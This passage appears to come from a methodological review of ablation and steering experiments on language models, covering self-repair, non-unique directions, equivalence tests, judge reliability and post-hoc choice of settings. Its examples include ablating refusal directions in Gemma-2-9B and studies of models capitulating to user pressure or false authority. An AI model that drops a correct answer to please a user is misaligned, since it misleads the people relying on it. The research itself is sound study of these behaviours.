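When an ablation leaves an outcome unchanged, other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reported that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, a later layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might make it less sensitive to losing them. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found the same for individual attention heads in several families of models. This self-repair was incomplete and varied between prompts, and it sometimes overshot the original effect.

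Some of the change after an ablation comes from rescaling. Models rescale the residual stream before reading from it, so removing one part enlarges the rest. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8) when rescaled to length one. If an ablation removes the first coordinate, the remaining vector (0, 4) becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1 instead of 0.8, although the ablation didn't alter it directly. Rushing and Nanda identified this as one source of self-repair. Another is that some neurons normally suppress the model's leading answer, but do so less once an ablation has weakened that answer.

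Compensation can produce a false dissociation. Suppose that style and arithmetic both depend on an attention head, but other components can take over its role only in arithmetic. Removing the head changes the style and leaves arithmetic intact, so the head appears to have nothing to do with arithmetic.

Researchers can measure compensation by removing a part twice, first with all later parts held at their values from an intact run, then with the later parts free to respond. The difference between the two losses is the amount of compensation. They can also remove the likely backups, as in the experiments on backup heads in GPT-2-small. For directions, researchers usually remove the component at every layer, as Jalal-Kamali did, so that no later layer can restore it. A later layer could still produce the same behaviour along a different direction.

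No later layer can compensate for a removal at the last layer, but the affected behaviour can still appear in another form later in the text. After centred ablation removed the opening refusals from Gemma-2-9B's answers, 116 of 240 answers still avoided the harmful request later, for example by remarking that it was harmful. Dang and Ngo found a separate direction for this evasion, nearly perpendicular to the one removed. Similarly, removing the direction for anger mainly suppressed the punctuation of shouted dialogue, and anger appeared in the narration instead. A measure that covers only the first words of an answer would miss both changes.

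### Directions that are not unique

Even with good controls, the fitted direction may be one of many that would have given the same result. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can recover a unique persona vector from a model's behaviour without further assumptions. For small changes, steering with a vector v at strength α shifts the scores the model gives to possible next tokens by about αJv, where the matrix J records how much each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, then Jv₀ = 0 and

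J(v + v₀) = Jv.

Steering with v + v₀ therefore has the same effect as steering with v, although the two vectors may point in quite different directions.

The argument is less general than the researchers claim. J differs from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to be inert for all prompts at once. There may also be no completely inert direction, since a model with about 50,000 possible tokens and 4,000 dimensions has more than enough scores for every direction to change at least one. The researchers expect that far fewer directions change the scores strongly, which would make many directions nearly inert. That is enough to cause a practical problem but not to establish exact equivalence.

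Their experiment adds little support. They steered two models towards formality, politeness and humour, and found that adding a random perpendicular component to the vector made a negligible difference. But in the larger set of runs, steering with the perpendicular component alone scored 96% to 101% as high as steering with the fitted vector. The more likely explanation is that neither vector did much, because Qwen's formality scores were already above 0.9 out of 1 without steering. The alternative is that random directions also make text more formal, polite and funny, but in Raj's experiment, where the fitted vectors clearly worked, random ones did not.

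Two vectors that have the same effect when added can have different effects when removed. Suppose the output is proportional to the first coordinate of the activation. Adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 1) then change the output equally. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (2, 0) leaves (0, 0), so the output is zero. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead leaves (1, −1), so half of the output remains. A steering vector can therefore contain a component that has no effect when added but makes ablation less effective. This is another reason why adding a direction may steer a trait even though ablating it fails to remove the trait, as in the Big Five experiments.

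A simple check is to fit the direction again on different data. The directions from Jalal-Kamali's two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the method was fairly stable. A second fitting method detected derailing about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 on the two halves, but its two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. A direction can therefore detect a behaviour well without being unique. Stability doesn't guarantee uniqueness either, because both halves came from the same set of requests, so both directions could contain the same correlated or inert parts. Fitting on a different kind of request would be a stricter test. It corresponds to one of the conditions under which Venkatesh and Kurapath expect a direction to become identifiable, which is having data from several settings where the accidental correlations differ.

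| Control | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random vector of the same length | Any vector of that length has the effect | Whether the random vector disturbs the model more or less than the fitted one |
| Remove a random direction | Faults in the procedure, or sensitivity to any small removal | Damage from removing a large part of the activation |
| Remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions | Losing that many arbitrary dimensions has the effect | Damage from removing a larger share of the activation |
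| Remove directions that carry the same share of the activation | The size of the removal explains the effect | Correlated features |
| Shuffle the labels and refit | The examples or the fitting method produce the effect without the behaviour | How much of the behaviour survives in each shuffled vector |
| Match the change in unrelated outputs | General disruption of the outputs | Correlated features |
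| Use directions for related behaviours or tasks | Any meaningful direction has the effect | What the directions share, if several of them work |
| Use matched pairs, or swap the answer letters | The particular surface features that the researcher varied or held fixed | Features nobody thought to test |
| Shorten the vector to the size of natural differences | The effect requires an abnormally large push | Whether later layers use the changed value in the normal way |
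| Centre the direction, or remove only the excess | The loss of a constant shared by all activations | Other kinds of unnatural state |
| Remove at every layer, or remove likely backups too | Restoration of the direction, or compensation by those backups | Other routes to the same behaviour |
| Refit on new data | Chance features of one sample | Correlated or inert parts common to both samples |

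## Controls on the measurement: showing that something did not change

Every dissociation includes a claim that some outcome did not change, and researchers often support this claim with a p-value above 0.05. This is weak evidence, because a small or noisy test can miss even a large change. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls it a fundamental mistake to read such a result as "no difference", and says the mistake remains common despite repeated warnings.

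In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models trivia questions with a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source", and fitted a direction for such endorsements. Removing it from Qwen3.5-27B's activations lowered the rate of wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2%. They then tested the model on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro and 200 from GSM8K. GSM8K accuracy fell by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval for the change of −13.6 to +5.7. The intervals for both benchmarks included zero in all five models they tested. They report detecting no change, but add that losses of roughly 6 to 14 points remain possible and that their results do not show that capabilities are preserved in general.

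### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test can show that any change is too small to matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can show that a change is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard version of an equivalence test, two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a loss at least that large, and the other does the same for a gain. With each test at the 5% level, both are significant when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

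In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how hints about a user's race, gender or age change the films a model recommends, and removed the corresponding directions from the activations of three models. To check for damage, they ran 500 MMLU questions with and without the removal. When they removed exactly the component along a direction, the largest change in accuracy was −0.6 percentage points, a net loss of three questions. They give no confidence interval.

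The interval depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If the model loses l correct answers and gains g among n questions, the change is (g − l)/n and its standard error is

√(l + g − (l − g)²/n) / n.

Suppose the model lost 20 correct answers and gained 17. The standard error is √(37 − 9/500)/500, or about 1.2 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the net change of −0.6 points, from −2.6 to +1.4. The interval fits within a margin of 3 points but not one of 2. The table compares this case with two others that have the same net loss. Its p-values come from McNemar's test of whether losses and gains are equally likely.

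| Lost | Gained | p-value | 90% interval | Within 3 points? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.63 | −2.0 to +0.8 | yes | yes |
| 20 | 17 | 0.74 | −2.6 to +1.4 | yes | no |
| 60 | 57 | 0.85 | −4.2 to +3.0 | no | no |

The p-value is highest in the last row, where the evidence for no change is weakest. Reading a high p-value as support for "no change" would therefore rank these three results in reverse order.

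A model can keep its score while answering many questions differently, because the changes often cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses public benchmark results to compare original models with their compressed versions. Across 1,707 comparisons, the median share of answers that changed was about five times the median net change in accuracy.

Researchers can calculate a paired interval only if they keep the result for each question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 problems in each condition but had not linked them across conditions, so it could compare only the averages of three runs. Kumar and Chopra used the same questions before and after the removal, but their capability intervals are as wide as one would expect from two separate sets. If Qwen3.5 lost 18 correct GSM8K answers and gained 10, a paired 95% interval would run from −9.2 to +1.2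 percentage points instead of −13.6 to +5.7, with no further testing.

More questions are often necessary too. With 37 changed answers in 500, even an observed change of zero would give an interval from about −2.0 to +2.0, so this test could hardly ever meet a margin of 2 points. For an 80% chance of meeting a margin δ when the true change is zero, a researcher needs about

n = c(2.93/δ)²

questions, where c is the share of answers that change. With c = 7.4%, as in the example, a margin of 3 points requires about 700 questions and a margin of 2 requires about 1,600.

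### Choosing the margin and checking the test

The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models that differ in their internal routing. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the models' prediction error, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the interval can therefore often get either result. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets the margin at twice a measured tolerance, which at least gives readers a reason for the number.

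A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. Four of the models tested scored significantly differently in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, yet all four passed the equivalence test. A 10-point margin may suit a comparison of languages, but it would do little to support a claim that an ablation leaves mathematical performance unchanged.

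The margin must also apply to the setting that produced the main effect. Yan and colleagues' exact removal changed MMLU by at most 0.6 points and lowered the share of race-related films by 5.9 points in one of Qwen3-8B's tests. Their larger effect, a fall of 12.8 points, came from subtracting five times the component, which also lowered MMLU by 2.8 points. The interval around that MMLU drop would be narrowest if the model had lost 14 correct answers and gained none. Even then, the 90% interval would run from −4.0 to −1.6, which extends past a margin of 3 points. Yan and colleagues describe capabilities as robust throughout, but their evidence supports this much better for exact removal than for the stronger intervention.

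An unchanged score is evidence that an ablation did no damage only if the test could have detected damage. Llama-3-8B scored close to chance on MMLU when Yan and colleagues put the questions in its chat format, so removing a direction could hardly have lowered the score. They switched to plain text, which raised it to 70.4%. In Qwen3-8B, adding an instruction to ignore demographics raised the score from 63.4% to 73.4%. They attribute this to the changed prompt format, since the instruction has nothing to do with the questions. A format effect of 10 points could easily hide a small loss of ability if the format differed between the two runs being compared.

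One safeguard is to include a comparison where a difference should appear. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* ran the same analysis on a different kind of routing and found a difference of 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), so its measure was sensitive enough to detect one. An ablation study could do the same by deliberately damaging the model and checking that the benchmark score falls.

### A direction that had to pass a test before ablation

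Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, planned their measurements of capitulation unusually carefully. A model capitulates when it gives a correct answer and abandons it after the user objects. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models up to 568 trivia questions each. The user then expressed doubt, cited an expert, expressed disappointment or mentioned other people's opinions, with five wordings for each kind of objection. A "flip" is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one.

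Before collecting data, the researchers published six hypotheses, the list of models, the order of the experiments and the rules for deciding each result. This practice, called preregistration, lets readers tell planned analyses from those added later.

They fitted each direction as a difference in means between cases where the model flipped and cases where it held firm, comparing only cases with the same question. The direction then had to pass a test with two conditions before they would ablate it as a candidate:

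- It had to distinguish flips from holds with an AUROC of at least 0.70, on questions left out when fitting it.
- It had to score more than two standard deviations above the average for directions fitted to shuffled labels.

As a positive control, they used the same procedure to find a direction that distinguishes conversations with an objection from those without. Its AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models, so a failure to find a capitulation direction did not mean the procedure was broken.

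The first condition was stricter than a significance test. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.632, above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.580 but below the required 0.70. Only the three largest models passed, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, passed narrowly with 0.710. That pass is doubtful because Aamir and Bin Adil report the AUROC at each model's best layer, and the highest of about 30 values is likely to be somewhat too high.

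They ablated the direction at every layer and measured flips only on new questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the ablation. For comparison, they also ablated the failed direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before | Change after ablation | Difference from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
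| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 [−8.3, −1.2] | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 [−5.9, +2.1] | 2.7 (z = 1.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 [−2.0, +4.8] | 6.2 (z = 2.5) |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that ablation works where the direction clearly passes the test and does nothing where it fails or barely passes. They conclude this because the first interval excludes zero and the middle one includes it. They do not test the differences in the last column.

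### Testing the difference between two effects

If one effect is significant and another is not, the two effects may still be equal. Suppose an ablation has the same real effect on two outcomes, and two independent experiments each have a 50% chance of detecting it. Half the time, exactly one result will be significant, which could be mistaken for a dissociation.

The difference needs its own test. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors in the table are 7.1/3.92 = 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. When two effects come from separate data, the standard error of their difference is

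√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

For the two Qwen models, the difference is 2.7 points with a standard error of 2.7, so z is about 1 and p is about 0.32. The 95% interval runs from 8.0 points in favour of the larger model to 2.6 points against it. The data therefore do not show that ablating the good direction worked better than ablating the failed one. The smaller model's interval also contains −4.8.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ by 6.2 points, with a standard error of 2.5 (z = 2.5, p ≈ 0.014). The difference remains statistically significant after correcting for two comparisons. But the two models also differ in their training, so this does not show that the quality of the direction caused the difference. Ablating a poor direction in Qwen2.5-7B would be a better comparison.

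When both effects are measured on the same model and the same questions, they may be correlated, and the formula above can give a value that is too high or too low. Resampling the questions and recalculating both effects each time accounts for this correlation.

Claiming that two effects are equal requires an equivalence test on their difference. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports a preregistered equivalence test of whether steering affects a model's harmful and beneficial conformity to its peers equally. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two effects were equivalent within a margin of 0.05. The paper also describes them as staying together in a larger Qwen model, but their difference there reached 0.07, which is outside that margin.

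### Putting two outcomes on a common scale

Aamir and Bin Adil measured every effect as a change in a flip rate, so subtracting one effect from another makes sense. Most dissociations compare unlike outcomes, such as a style rating and an MMLU score, and subtracting 0.6 MMLU points from 12 rating points is meaningless until the researcher chooses a common scale. One option is to divide each effect by the spread of the random-direction effects, as Kocielnik and colleagues did.

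The choice of scale can change the conclusion. Suppose an ablation lowers sycophancy from 50% to 40% and accuracy from 95% to 92%. In percentage points, sycophancy fell more, by 10 compared with 3. In log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), accuracy fell more, by 0.50 compared with 0.41. Log odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where the same number of points is a larger relative change in the rarer outcome. A single dissociation that depends on the scale is therefore weak evidence. But if one outcome falls and the other rises, no order-preserving rescaling can make them move in the same direction.

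A more reliable solution is to design outcomes that share a scale from the start. Kumar and Chopra did this in a second experiment with the same wrong answers. Either the verified source or a user claiming expertise endorsed the answer, and they removed a direction fitted to one kind of endorsement or the other. They report intervals for each effect but do not test the differences between effects. The last two columns of the table give those tests, which treat the effects as independent.

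| Model | Direction removed | Change with source's endorsement | Change with user's endorsement | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 | 52.8 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 | user | −10.8 | −41.6 | 30.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 | 85.9 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS | user | −9.4 | −16.1 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 | 27.1 | 4.8 |
| OLMo-3.1 | user | 0.0 | −33.8 | 33.8 | 9.0 |

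Most of these differences are far too large to be chance. The exception is the user direction in GPT-OSS, where the evidence is only borderline, so the evidence for a double dissociation in that model comes mostly from the source direction. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did (33.8), so the source direction in that model is clearly not specific to sources, although it affects agreement with sources more.

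The GPT-OSS result is also surprising because the model's source and user directions have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Removing one direction leaves only about 10% of the other's length, yet the two removals changed agreement with sources by 77.5 and 9.4 points. Kumar and Chopra suggest that a small part specific to each kind of endorsement explains the difference, but say they have not isolated it.

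The reported interval for OLMo-3.1's 0.0 runs from 0.0 to 0.0, but this does not prove that nothing changed. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the observed answers. If none of those answers changed, no resample can contain a change, however few answers there are. With 100 questions and no changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%.

### Ceilings and unequal reliability

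An easy benchmark can hide a loss of ability. Suppose an ablation lowers a model's log odds of answering correctly by 0.4 on every question. Accuracy would fall from 60% to 50% on a hard test, but only from 98% to 97% on an easy one, a drop few experiments could detect. If the researcher measures persona behaviour with a test like the hard one and capability with a test like the easy one, a uniform loss will look like a dissociation.

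The same problem occurs near the floor. OLMo-2 solved only 12.0% of the GSM8K problems before Kumar and Chopra's ablation, so its unchanged score is poor evidence that the ablation left its mathematical ability intact. Where possible, researchers should choose tests on which the unmodified model scores in the middle of the range.

Researchers can also measure some outcomes more reliably than others. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o label each recommended film as associated with a particular race, gender or age group, or as neutral. A person then relabelled 30 films for each category and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the labels for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

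Errors in labelling make real effects look smaller. If the true share of films with a label is t, and a proportion e of all labels is wrong in either direction, the measured share is

t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = e + (1 − 2e)t.

The measured change is therefore 1 − 2e times the true change in t. If we treat the agreement rates as accuracy, a true fall of 10 points would be measured as 8.6 points for race, 6.6 for gender and 2.6 for age. An ablation that reduced all three equally could then seem to affect race but not age.

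Yan and colleagues found small or no reductions in age-related films in most tests. They attribute this to weaker personalisation by age, but poor labels may also be part of the reason. The calculation probably overstates the problem for some age groups, because all eleven disagreements were about whether a film was for adults or neutral, and labels for children's films may be much more reliable.

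### Five measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil describe five hazards that affected their measurements. The first is numerical precision. Researchers often run models with 16-bit numbers to save memory, but switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed about one label in ten, even with the same model, prompt and method of choosing words. Agreement with the 32-bit labels was 88.4% and 89.6% for the two common 16-bit formats. Aamir and Bin Adil had required 95%, so they used 32-bit numbers throughout.

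Many of the changes would cancel, so flip rates would be off by less than 10 points. If 60 of 600 labels changed at random in either direction, the rate would typically move by about 1.3 points. That is still large compared with an effect of 4.8 points, so both conditions need the same precision.

The second hazard is combining different outcomes. A model that stops defending a correct answer may give a wrong answer or no answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain doubt caused more flips to a wrong answer than disappointment, with an odds ratio of 0.41 for disappointment relative to doubt. Including cases with no answer changed the ratio to 1.47, which points the other way but was not significant.

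The third came from the wording of the objections. The original wording asked the model to reconsider, and the model gave no answer in 0.9% of cases. Three of the new wordings omitted this request, and the rate rose to between 25% and 30%. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends. In between 50% and 99% of the apparent withdrawals, the model disputed the premise in this way.

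The fourth hazard was that ablation required a different program from the one used for ordinary conversations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ablation program produced repetitive loops in 13% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the ordinary program. The loops were equally common with and without ablation, so they should not have created a false effect. But looping text can't be used to judge whether the model would have held its answer, which weakens the finding that ablation had no effect in Llama.

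The last hazard arose when they searched for individual attention heads that predict flips. They had planned to require each head to score two standard deviations above its own average with shuffled labels. For some heads, a few extreme shuffled scores made the standard deviation so large that hardly any real score could pass. The best head in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840 and missed its threshold of 0.924, although it exceeded a second threshold of 0.821, the 95th percentile of the highest scores that shuffling produced across all heads. The researchers kept the result from the planned threshold as their main result, reported the result from the second beside it, and recommend using only the second in future.

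### Checking the judge

Every flip in the capitulation study depends on the judgement of another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. To check it, one of the researchers labelled 200 answers without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 162, or 81.0%. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ is 0.351, which gives κ = 0.707. This just exceeds the preregistered minimum of 0.70, but with only 200 answers its 95% interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.79.

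The judge's errors were uneven, and it marked as incorrect 14 (15%) of the 92 answers that the researcher considered correct. Such mistakes make an answer that the model held look like a flip. The sample came from two of the smallest models. The same error rate cannot plausibly apply to Qwen2.5-7B, because that model's entire flip rate after ablation was 13.0%. The judge presumably makes fewer mistakes on the larger model, but Aamir and Bin Adil did not measure its error rate there.

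An ablation can change how a model phrases its answers, and this can change how often the judge misreads them. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 10% of held answers as flips before the ablation and 5% afterwards, because the new answers are more direct. The measured flip rate would then fall by more than 4 points, nearly the whole reported effect, even if the model flipped just as often. One way to test for this is to have someone label answers from both conditions, without knowing which is which, and compare the judge's labels with theirs in each condition.

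Two judges can agree on most replies and still give very different estimates of a steering effect. Kumar and Chopra added their authority direction while a user repeatedly asserted a false claim, and had two models judge whether Qwen3.5 gave in. The judges agreed on 85.3% of replies, but steering increased capitulation by 18.6 points according to one judge and 40.2 according to the other. In OLMo-2, the estimates were +7.4 and −0.3. The increase in Qwen3.5 is well supported, since both intervals exclude zero, but its size is uncertain.

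Simple answer-matching programs can fail too. In one case, OLMo-3.1 stated that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added "Born in 1961" as its answer. The program counted this as a recovery from the false claim, although the model had just repeated that claim. Kumar and Chopra disclose such cases but do not say how many there were in total.

### Choosing outcomes and settings after seeing the results

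A researcher who measures many outcomes can almost always find two that look different. If an ablation affects ten outcomes equally and each test has an independent 50% chance of detecting the effect, the chance of getting at least one significant and one non-significant result is 99.8%. Reporting only those two results would suggest a dissociation even though the ablation affected both outcomes equally.

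Choosing the strength or the layer after seeing the results creates a similar problem. For several experiments, Kumar and Chopra report the setting with the largest effect, and they acknowledge that their intervals do not account for this selection. Their best setting for steering Gemma-4 made it switch to the wrong answer in 10.6% of cases, but the rate was only 1.7% when they ran the same setting again. They rightly do not count the first result as a robust effect.

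Yan and colleagues chose the strength separately for each of 18 combinations of model and demographic category, picking the one that most reduced the targeted recommendations. The reduction was significant in seven combinations, and in three of those they describe the other category as unchanged, without testing for equivalence. None of these three reductions was significant at exact removal, and the chosen strengths were two or five times higher. Strengths that high reverse the component, as Cho and colleagues' intervention on moral values does, so the results cannot show what happens when it is absent.

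Using separate data for choosing and testing would reduce this problem. Raj sets a limit on how much a steering vector may reduce capability, chooses the strongest setting within that limit, and then tests it on new data. A setting can stay within the limit on the first data and exceed it on the new data, and only the new data gives a fair estimate of the capability lost.

Preregistration deals with the choice of outcomes, provided researchers also report which planned work they did not do. Aamir and Bin Adil's plan required them to ablate the direction in Qwen2.5-14B because it had passed the test, but they postponed this to stay within their budget. They disclose the omission and predict that the ablation would have no effect. They also report that one of their preregistered predictions was refuted. They had expected objections to turn more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct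 in models of every size, but the ratio between the two rates fell from 5.0 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.7 in the largest.
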